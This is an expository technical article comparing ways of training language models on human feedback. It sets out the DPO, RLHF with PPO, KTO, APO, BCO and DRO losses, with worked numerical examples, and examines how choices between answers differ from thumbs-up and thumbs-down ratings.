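# Training language models on human utility or on preference likelihood: which gives better open-ended answers

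## Two ways to train a language model on human feedback

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. To make it a useful assistant, developers collect people's judgements of its answers and train it to write more of what people liked. One way is to maximize the probability of people's recorded choices between two answers; the leading example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The other is to score each answer with a mathematical model of how much a person values it and train the language model to raise that score, as in Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Researchers disagree about which gives better answers to questions with no single right answer, and which carries over better to unfamiliar subjects.

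*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and choosing the one or two points that matter most. A developer can show a person both replies and record which one they prefer, or show the replies separately and record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each.

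Choosing between two replies records different information from giving each one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One person may find both a warm reply and a blunt reply helpful but like the warm one a little more, while another likes the warm reply and finds the blunt one insulting. Both people choose the warm reply, but the first gives two thumbs-up and the second gives one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. The first person's ratings don't show which reply they liked more.

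### Questions without an answer key

Open-ended generation means writing answers that have no single correct form, such as advice, summaries or stories. *MinosEval* (2025), a paper on grading such answers, contrasts open-ended questions with closed-ended ones like multiple choice, which have a short answer fixed in advance. Scoring methods built for clear answers work less well on open-ended questions because good answers to them vary in style and content.

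Open-ended requests make up much of what people ask chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort short English messages from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and it classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended. The researchers then collected both separate ratings and choices between pairs for a sample of answers. Each example was judged by 25 people, who often disagreed. Since opinions differ even in a large panel, any method of training on feedback has to combine them into a single direction in which to adjust the model.

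### From pretraining to a reference model

Human feedback comes late in training. In the Stanford lecture *The Post-Training Frontier*, Sharma (2026) lists the usual order: pretraining on very large amounts of text, mostly from the internet; a smaller round on more targeted material; supervised fine-tuning; and then reinforcement learning, often from human feedback. After pretraining alone, a model can only continue text. Lambert points out that it may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

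Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by training the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million. But imitation raises the probability of one particular wording, token by token, and includes no examples of what to avoid. Training on human feedback works on whole answers and includes bad ones as well as good ones.

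Before training on feedback, developers usually set aside a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They use it to measure how far the trained model, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from its starting point. Both models assign a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

### From choices to a reward

To learn from choices, one needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

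$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether two answers are both excellent or both poor.

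This is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the preference model requires that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give this example in *Preference learning made easy* and note that real preferences need not follow this rule. The model also can't represent a cycle in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

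Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, starts from this formula. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a number. They tune it until the Bradley-Terry formula, fed with those numbers, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Then they train the language model to write answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

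$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

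This term measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. For each of many answers written by the trained model, we divide the trained model's probability of writing it by the reference model's, then average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models agree. If only the two replies about the presentation were possible and the reference model wrote each half the time, a shift to a 70/30 split in favour of the warm one would give 0.08, and a shift to 90/10 would give 0.37. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this drift.

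The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, or collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives both reasons. The usual algorithm for this last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has the model write new answers, scores them, adjusts the model slightly and repeats. This process is slow and often unstable.

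### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is a known result, that the penalised objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model's probability for each answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

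Small values of $\beta$ make this factor very steep. In the earlier case with only two possible replies, if 70% of people prefer the warm one, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is 0.85. With $\beta = 1$, the best model writes the warm reply 70% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the settings Rafailov and colleagues tried, it writes the warm reply about 4,800 times for every time it writes the other.

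The formula is of little direct use, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a person's choice that contains nothing but the two language models. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stand for how many times likelier the trained model is than the reference model to write answer $y$. With $y_w$ for the answer the person chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, the DPO loss is

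$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ is the trained model's probability of writing the chosen answer divided by the reference model's. Its logarithm is the answer's implied reward, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Subtracting the rejected answer's implied reward, the logarithm of $\rho(y_l)$, gives the margin by which training has favoured the person's choice, and $\beta$ scales this margin. The logistic function converts the scaled margin into the probability that Bradley-Terry would give the person's choice if the implied rewards were the true ones. The negative logarithm makes the loss smaller as this probability rises, and the expectation averages the loss over all recorded choices. At the start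 of training the two models are identical, so every margin is zero, every choice has a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL divergence constraint as implicit, entering through the reference model, which is the denominator of $\rho$. The loss has no term that measures KL divergence. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in the model's probabilities is enough to fit the recorded choices, so the model stays closer to its starting point.

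Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the implied rewards misorder the pair. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change it. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the model could degenerate. A known weakness is that the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster. Lambert describes this as a common pattern in DPO training. The lost probability shifts to other answers, possibly ones that no person ever judged.

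### Maximising value instead of predicting choices

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train the language model to maximise the value that a model of human judgement assigns to each answer, rather than the probability of recorded choices. The value depends on whether the answer is better or worse than some baseline, so training needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. They expected such labels to be weaker evidence than choices, but cheaper to collect and far more plentiful, since users can supply them in ordinary use by clicking a thumbs-up button.

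Ethayarajh and colleagues call this value "utility". KTO computes it with a formula adapted from one that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's decisions about gambles with money. It doesn't measure actual benefit, such as whether the anxious speaker slept better or gave a better talk. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the function is "almost certainly different" from the way people perceive the quality of text. Experiments are needed to show whether maximising it helps users.

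RLHF has a similar gap. The usual justification for summing up a person's preferences in one number is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem. If someone's preferences satisfy a few conditions, including being complete and having no cycles, a single utility function can represent them. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, *RLHF Book*, argues that essentially none of the conditions hold for human feedback. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on framing, and mix several qualities that the reward model has to combine into one number.

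RLHF with PPO combines the two aims. Its last stage maximises a score for each answer, much as KTO does. The score comes from a reward model that developers trained to make recorded choices probable, which is the aim of DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, and with perfect training, RLHF and DPO produce the same model.

### What comparisons mix together

Comparing DPO with KTO or PPO rarely isolates a single difference, because the methods differ in the form of the data, the loss, and the source of the answers.

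| Method | Human record | What training maximises | Usual source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A choice between two answers | Probability of the recorded choices | A fixed set |
| RLHF with PPO | A choice between two answers, used to fit the reward model | Learned reward minus the drift penalty | The model itself, during training |
| KTO | A good or bad label for each answer | Modelled value of each answer | A fixed set |

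If PPO beats DPO, the cause may be the loss or the new answers PPO generates during training. To separate the two, researchers have built versions of DPO that also generate new answers, and Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO on a fixed set of answers.

The effect of the data's form is harder to isolate, because most public datasets record choices. To train KTO on them, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair, labelling the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad, which gives two labels per choice. They call this assumption naive. In the presentation example, it would label the blunt reply bad even though the person found both replies helpful. Testing on split pairs keeps the underlying judgements the same, so it is a fair test of the loss. It is much weaker evidence of how KTO would perform on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data it was designed for.

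Lambert says the choice among DPO and related methods matters far less than the starting model and the data. If that is right, holding the data fixed is even more important, because when a study changes both the loss and the data, an effect of the data may well be mistaken for an effect of the loss.

### Win rates and two kinds of generalisation

With no answer key, researchers usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer. The judge may be a person or another language model. Formally, with $\pi_{0}$ as the source of the comparison answers,

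$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{0}}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, is the only measure of a model that is consistent with both what people prefer and how often the model writes each answer. They also show that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, whereas RLHF directly optimises a form of win rate when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

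A win rate means little without knowing which answers were compared and who judged them. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise posts from the web forum Reddit. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. In a direct comparison of the two methods, human judges preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of cases. GPT-4's preferred method depended on its instructions. It chose DPO's summaries in 54% of cases when the instructions mentioned conciseness and in 47% when they did not.

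Win rate also doesn't match the goal of the utility approach, because it counts a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one. A method that produces fewer but much larger improvements can therefore have a lower win rate even if people value its answers more on average.

Doing well under domain shift, when prompts come from a different field, is a stronger form of generalisation than doing well on new prompts of the same kind, such as Reddit posts that were not in the training set. Rafailov and colleagues tested the stronger form by having their Reddit-trained models summarise news articles. When each model always picked its likeliest next token, DPO's summaries beat those supplied with the articles 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. This gap is the sounder evidence on transfer, since both methods were tested on the same articles against the same summaries. DPO's drop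 from 61% on Reddit posts to 36% on news does not show that it lost skill, because the comparison summaries changed along with the subject.

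## How KTO turns a model of human utility into a loss

KTO adapts a formula from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as what they expected. For example, a worker who expected a $2,000 bonus sees a $1,000 bonus as a loss. People are also less sensitive to changes farther from the reference point, so an increase in a gain from $100 to $200 feels larger than one from $1,100 to $1,200. Losses affect them more strongly than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion.

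Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper expresses all this in a value function of $d = z - z_0$, the distance of the outcome $z$ from the reference point $z_0$:

$$v = \begin{cases} d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for gains } (d \ge 0) \\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} & \text{for losses } (d < 0) \end{cases}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ bends the curve and $\lambda$ makes it steeper for losses. To fit them, Tversky and Kahneman offered people gambles for money and asked what guaranteed payment would be as attractive as each gamble. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the median values as $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, and note that the curve varies from person to person.

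With the median values, gaining $100 is worth about 58 units and gaining $200 about 106, a little less than double. Losing $100 is worth about −129. Someone would therefore accept a coin toss that might lose them $100 only if they could win at least about $251. This calculation leaves out the part of prospect theory that describes how people misjudge probabilities. KTO leaves it out too, because people never see the full range of answers a language model might have given.

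### From money to answers

Prospect theory assigns utility to amounts of money, and KTO replaces the money with an answer's implied reward, $\log\rho(y)$. An implied reward of 5 means that the trained model is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the answer, and −5 means the reverse. The RLHF solution given earlier justifies this choice, because in a perfectly trained model the implied reward is proportional to the true reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

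During training, though, the implied reward shows only how far the model has moved from the reference model. A person labels the answer good or bad, and the model's probabilities determine where it falls on the value curve.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the power function with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the power function's exponent made training numerically unstable. The slope of $d^{\,0.88}$ grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero, and at the start of training every answer sits exactly at the reference point, where $d = 0$. The logistic function has the same general shape, flattening in both directions, but its slope is finite everywhere. Unlike the power function, it is also bounded above and below.

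The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising an answer from the reference point to 10 units above it lifts its value from 0.50 to 0.73, and another 10 units lift it to 0.88. With $\beta = 1$, the first 10 units bring the value almost to its maximum. In prospect theory, a larger $\beta$ describes a person who is more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses. In DPO, $\beta$ comes from the drift penalty instead, but its practical effect is similar, since moving the model further adds little once it has gained most of the available value.

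Finally, KTO replaces the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. The weight depends on the answer's label, whereas the use of the original $\lambda$ depended on which side of the reference point an outcome fell. A desirable answer therefore gets the weight $\lambda_D$ even when it is below the reference point. The two schemes match only once training has put every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. Both weights are 1 by default, which gives KTO no loss aversion.

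### The KTO loss

Putting these changes together gives each labelled answer the value

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - \log\rho(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled bad} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

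Here $\lambda_y$ is the weight that matches the label, and it only keeps the loss from going negative. Training raises the value of a good answer by making it more likely and the value of a bad answer by making it less likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. The reference point $z_0$ is therefore, in principle, the average implied reward of the trained model's own answers, which equals the KL divergence from the reference model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Each training step treats $z_0$ as fixed and adjusts only the answer's implied reward.

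The reference point is meant to discourage crude improvements. Suppose the model makes the warm reply about the presentation more likely by becoming effusive about everything. The KL divergence also rises, so the reply gains little relative to $z_0$. To gain more, the model has to learn something more specific about why the reply was good.

### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ properly would require the model to write new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a microbatch, a small group of $m$ examples that the computer processes together, and matches each prompt with the answer to the next prompt:

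$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

The question about stage fright might be matched with an answer about spreadsheets. The mismatch is deliberate, because the matched answers would poorly represent the model's typical output. Developers often chose those answers as clear examples of good or bad, so their implied rewards tend to be extreme.

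A KL divergence can't be negative, so KTO replaces any negative average with zero, which biases the estimate upward. If the average were −2 in one microbatch and +2 in the next, KTO would use 0 and 2, which average 1 instead of 0. Training may also bias the estimate downward by making a bad answer less likely after any prompt, including one it wasn't written for.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that people's own reference points are biased too, because people give extra weight to answers they have judged recently. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the two biases are alike. Developers can also skip the estimate and set $z_0 = 0$ if SFT has already used the same good answers, because the estimate then quickly falls to about zero.

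### How DPO fits the same family

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a wider family, human-aware losses (HALOs), to which both KTO and DPO belong. A loss is a HALO if one can write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the implied reward times a scaling factor. The value function $v_{x,y}$ must never fall as its input rises. The coefficient $a_{x,y}$ is any number except zero, and is negative for answers that training should encourage. $C$ is a constant that depends on the data. None of these may depend on the trained model or the reference model. The distribution $Q$, which supplies the answers that make up the reference point, may depend on both.

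The formula becomes exactly the DPO loss when the implied reward is scaled by $\beta$, $v$ is $\log\sigma$, $a = -1$, $C = 0$, and $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected answer. Read this way, DPO also maximises a kind of human value, the value of the chosen answer to someone who compares it only with the rejected one. So DPO and KTO differ in their value functions and reference points as well as in their stated aims.

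| | Prospect theory | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has value | Money | Implied reward | Implied reward |
| Reference point | For example, what the person expected | The rejected answer | The model's typical answer, estimated |
| Gains | Flatten slowly | Flatten to a ceiling | Flatten to a ceiling |
| Losses | Flatten slowly, steeper than gains | Approach a straight line, steeper than gains | Flatten to a floor, as steep as gains by default |

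DPO is closer than KTO to Tversky and Kahneman's curve in loss aversion. After scaling by $\beta$, a gain of 2 raises DPO's value by 0.57, while a loss of 2 lowers it by 1.43, about 2.5 times as much. In default KTO, both changes are 0.38. KTO is closer to the curve for large losses because its sensitivity also fades as losses grow, while in DPO the gradient from a badly misordered pair stays near its maximum. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, giving KTO the DPO curve made the model worse on most benchmarks.

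Being a human-aware loss (HALO) is weak evidence that a loss reflects human values. The PPO loss is also a HALO, and Ethayarajh and colleagues chose "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" software, without claiming that such losses fully capture human behaviour. The definition does exclude some methods. When the trained and reference models are identical, every implied reward is zero, so a HALO's value can depend only on the data. That value is 0.69 per pair for DPO and 0.5 per answer for KTO with both weights at 1. Conditional SFT, which trains a model on answers tagged as good or bad, is not a HALO because its loss still depends on the model when the two models are identical.

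### Relative and absolute scoring

Suppose a good answer has an implied reward of +5 and a bad one has −3, with $\beta = 0.1$, both weights equal to 1, and $z_0$ fixed at 1. DPO compares the two answers with each other, so the margin is 8 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.371$. KTO compares each answer with $z_0$. The good answer is 4 above it and the bad one is 4 below, so each has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.401$.

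Now lower both implied rewards by 10, making each answer about 22,000 times less likely.

| | Rewards +5 and −3 | Rewards −5 and −13 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| KTO loss on the good answer | 0.401 | 0.646 |
| KTO loss on the bad answer | 0.401 | 0.198 |
| KTO losses added together | 0.803 | 0.843 |

The good answer has gone from 148 times more likely to 148 times less likely than before training. DPO's loss hasn't changed, because the margin is still 8. As described earlier, DPO can reach a low loss even as the answer people chose becomes much less likely. KTO scores each answer separately, so its loss on the good answer rises sharply. The drop in its loss on the bad answer offsets most of that, and the total rises by only 5%.

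The effect on the next training step is larger. If we leave out the common factor $\beta$, KTO now pushes the good answer up with a weight of 0.229 and the bad one down with a weight of 0.159, so it does more to bring the good answer back than to suppress the bad one further. DPO gives both a weight of 0.310, as it did before the fall.

KTO's scoring is absolute only in a limited sense. Raising both rewards by 10 would also give a loss of 0.843, because the bad answer would then be far above the reference point $z_0$. For a fixed margin, the loss is lowest when the two answers are equally far from $z_0$, on opposite sides. In real training $z_0$ also moves, and if it rose with the rewards it could cancel the penalty. But it can't fall below zero, and even with $z_0$ at zero the lowered pair would have a loss of about 0.837. An implied reward of zero means that an answer is as likely as it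 was before training, which doesn't guarantee that anyone would find it acceptable.

### Turning choices and ratings into labels

When a preference pair is split into an answer labelled good and one labelled bad, the good label can be misleading as well as the bad one. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Suppose the chosen answers deserve 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, but the model being trained already writes answers worth 9. Making the chosen answers more likely could then make the model worse. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and estimate that weaker models wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. DPO carries the same risk, but KTO explicitly labels those answers as good.

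Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried keeping only one labelled answer per prompt, which left no pairs. This tests whether KTO depends on pairing. But a label that came from comparing two answers is still a relative judgement, even after the other answer is removed.

Ratings are a better source, because the person judged each answer on a scale. The simplest approach is to count every rating above a threshold as good, perhaps giving extreme ratings more weight. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, used a dataset with five levels of helpfulness and counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Two answers rated 3 and 1 then both become bad examples for KTO, while DPO would still train the model to prefer the 3. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for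 Large Language Models Alignment*, instead compared each rating with the average in its training batch, so the same answer can be good in one batch and bad in another, depending on how the other answers were rated.

Real feedback rarely contains equal numbers of good and bad answers, and the two weights can compensate. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, the usual recommendation is

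$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

If there are ten bad examples for every good one, a developer can keep the bad examples from dominating training by setting $\lambda_U = 1$ and choosing $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. The good examples then have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. This range comes from experiments, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1 where avoiding bad answers matters most, as in preventing toxic output. The best ratio was 4:3 on a mixture of three preference datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

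The weights can correct an overall imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but not an imbalance between kinds of prompt. Jung and colleagues looked at UltraFeedback's ratings of answers by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and counted only a 5 as a thumbs-up. Conversational prompts had a fairly even mix of labels, while question-answering prompts had far fewer thumbs-up. A model trained on such labels may partly learn which kinds of question tend to get low ratings. Choices between two answers avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt. An early version of Jung and colleagues' method reweighted the examples to correct for the imbalance between kinds of prompt.

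### Other losses that score answers separately

Several later methods keep KTO's idea of scoring each answer by itself but change the curve or the reference point. The closest is Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. It still needs pairs, but its main version, APO-zero, has a separate term for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

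Apart from a constant, this is KTO's loss on a split pair with both weights at 1 and $z_0$ fixed at zero. It makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A second version, APO-down, reduces the probability of both answers but reduces that of the rejected one more. It is meant for models that already write better answers than the chosen ones, so the developer has to know whether this is the case to pick the right version.

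Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the method of Jung and colleagues, uses the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels as KTO for a different purpose. It trains the implied reward to tell good answers from bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho(y) - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta - \beta\log\rho(y))\big]$$

In BCO, the reference point $\delta$ is halfway between the average scaled implied reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones. Jung and colleagues prove that, on paired data, the BCO loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so reducing it also lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss. In the example with rewards of +5 and −3, the BCO loss is about 1.03 and the DPO loss is 0.371. BCO thus pursues DPO's aim with KTO's kind of data, so a developer who has only binary labels doesn't have to use a utility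 objective. If all the rewards fall by the same amount, the DPO loss doesn't change, and the BCO loss returns to its earlier value once $\delta$ has fallen by that amount too.

BCO and KTO also treat difficult examples differently. With $\beta = 0.1$, a good answer 30 units below the reference point gets a weight of about 0.95 in BCO and 0.05 in KTO. The answer therefore has little effect on KTO training, which is useful if the label is a mistake but loses information if the answer is merely hard to learn. Jung and colleagues also object that KTO keeps $z_0$ from falling below zero. They argue that the average implied reward of the training answers has to become negative as the model learns, so a floor at zero holds the model too close to its starting point. This argument is exact only when the reference model wrote those answers. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, a 2026 paper, uses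 binary labels to adapt models to individual users by subtracting an estimated "positive bias" from the negative examples.

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), from Richemond and colleagues, dispenses with thresholds and psychological curves. It takes the person's rating $s$ as a number and minimises a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(s - V(x) - \beta\log\rho(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

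A second network learns $V(x)$, a baseline for each prompt. It corresponds to the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in DPO. DRO trains on single answers, so nothing cancels and it has to estimate the term. If $\beta = 1$, the rating is 1 and the baseline is 0.4, the loss is zero when the answer is $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the answer becomes more likely than that, the loss rises again, whereas KTO's loss would keep falling, ever more slowly. With perfect training and data that covers every possible answer, DRO arrives at the same ideal model as RLHF.

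Richemond and colleagues trained small models on UltraFeedback and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge the answers. DRO's answers beat KTO's 63% of the time with a model of 770 million parameters and 58% with one of 3 billion. The comparison favours DRO somewhat, since it learned from the full ratings while KTO learned only whether each rating was above or below the batch average. In a more informative test of the reference point, Richemond and colleagues replaced DRO's separate baseline for each prompt with a single value for each batch, and its win rate against the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%. KTO also shares one reference point across a microbatch, so it may do somewhat worse when some prompts are much harder to answer well than others.

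## Mathematical arguments that the two objectives diverge

KTO and DPO can produce different models from the same recorded choices. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer three mathematical results to explain why KTO might perform better, but each depends on conditions that may not hold in practice.

### Examples the model gets badly wrong

According to Proposition 4.1 of the KTO paper, an answer's effect on training shrinks to zero as its implied reward gets further from the reference point in either direction, because the value curve flattens at both ends.

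Let $u = \beta[\log\rho(y) - z_0]$ be an answer's scaled distance from the reference point in KTO, and let $m = \beta[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)]$ be the scaled margin between two answers in DPO. Leaving out the common factor $\beta$, and with both of KTO's weights at 1, the strength of the push on an answer is

$$w_{\text{KTO}} = \sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big), \qquad w_{\text{DPO}} = 1-\sigma(m)$$

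| Scaled distance of a good answer, or scaled margin | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO and KTO treat well-learned examples almost alike, but at −4, where the model has the example badly wrong, DPO's update is more than 50 times as strong as KTO's. With $\beta = 0.1$, −4 corresponds to an implied reward 40 below the reference point. If $z_0$ is zero, a 200-token answer reaches that level when each token becomes only about 18% less likely on average.

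The proposition also requires that the gradient of the answer's log-probability is bounded. This is a mild condition, because the weight falls exponentially and the gradient would have to grow just as fast to cancel it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this can help, because human feedback is noisy. Suppose someone clicks thumbs-up on a useless answer by mistake. If the rest of the data makes the model unlikely to give such answers, the mistaken label soon has almost no effect on KTO. In DPO, a mistaken choice between two answers has more effect as the model learns to rank them correctly.

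This protection is missing at the start of training, though, when every implied reward is zero and a mislabelled answer has a weight of 0.25, the highest possible. Its weight falls only after other examples have moved its implied reward far from the reference point, which requires enough correct labels on similar answers.

The formula also treats a mistaken label the same way as a correct label on an unusual request. A few users might ask for harsh criticism of their short stories and give it a thumbs-up. If most of the data favours gentle feedback, training may push the harsh answers so far below the reference point that those ratings no longer count. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. With $\beta = 0.01$, an answer 40 below the reference point has a weight of 0.24, close to the maximum. But a mislabelled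 answer at the same distance gets the same weight, so lowering $\beta$ also removes most of the protection against noise.

### What choices don't reveal about value

Two reward functions can imply the same choices and the same best model but different amounts of human value (Theorem 4.2). The proof adds a number $h(x)$, which can vary by prompt, to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$. The best model stays the same because the addition multiplies every answer's score by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ divides out. The Bradley-Terry probabilities don't change either, as noted earlier. But the value, $\sigma(\beta[r(x,y) - z_0])$, changes if $z_0$ stays fixed.

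Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference point is zero, and the rewards are 2 for the warm reply about the presentation and 1 for the blunt one. The formula predicts that 73% of people choose the warm reply, and the replies' values are 0.88 and 0.73. Subtracting 3 from both rewards leaves the prediction at 73% but lowers the values to 0.27 and 0.12. Both replies have gone from gains to losses, but a record of choices would look the same.

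The weak point is the assumption that $z_0$ stays put. KTO defines the reference point as the average reward of the answers the model would write to the same prompt. Subtracting 3 from every answer's reward lowers that average by 3 as well:

$$\big(r(x,y) + h(x)\big) - \big(z_0(x) + h(x)\big) = r(x,y) - z_0(x)$$

If the model writes each reply half the time, the reference point moves from 1.5 to −1.5, but the values stay at 0.62 and 0.38. The theorem's conclusion therefore doesn't follow under KTO's own definition of the reference point.

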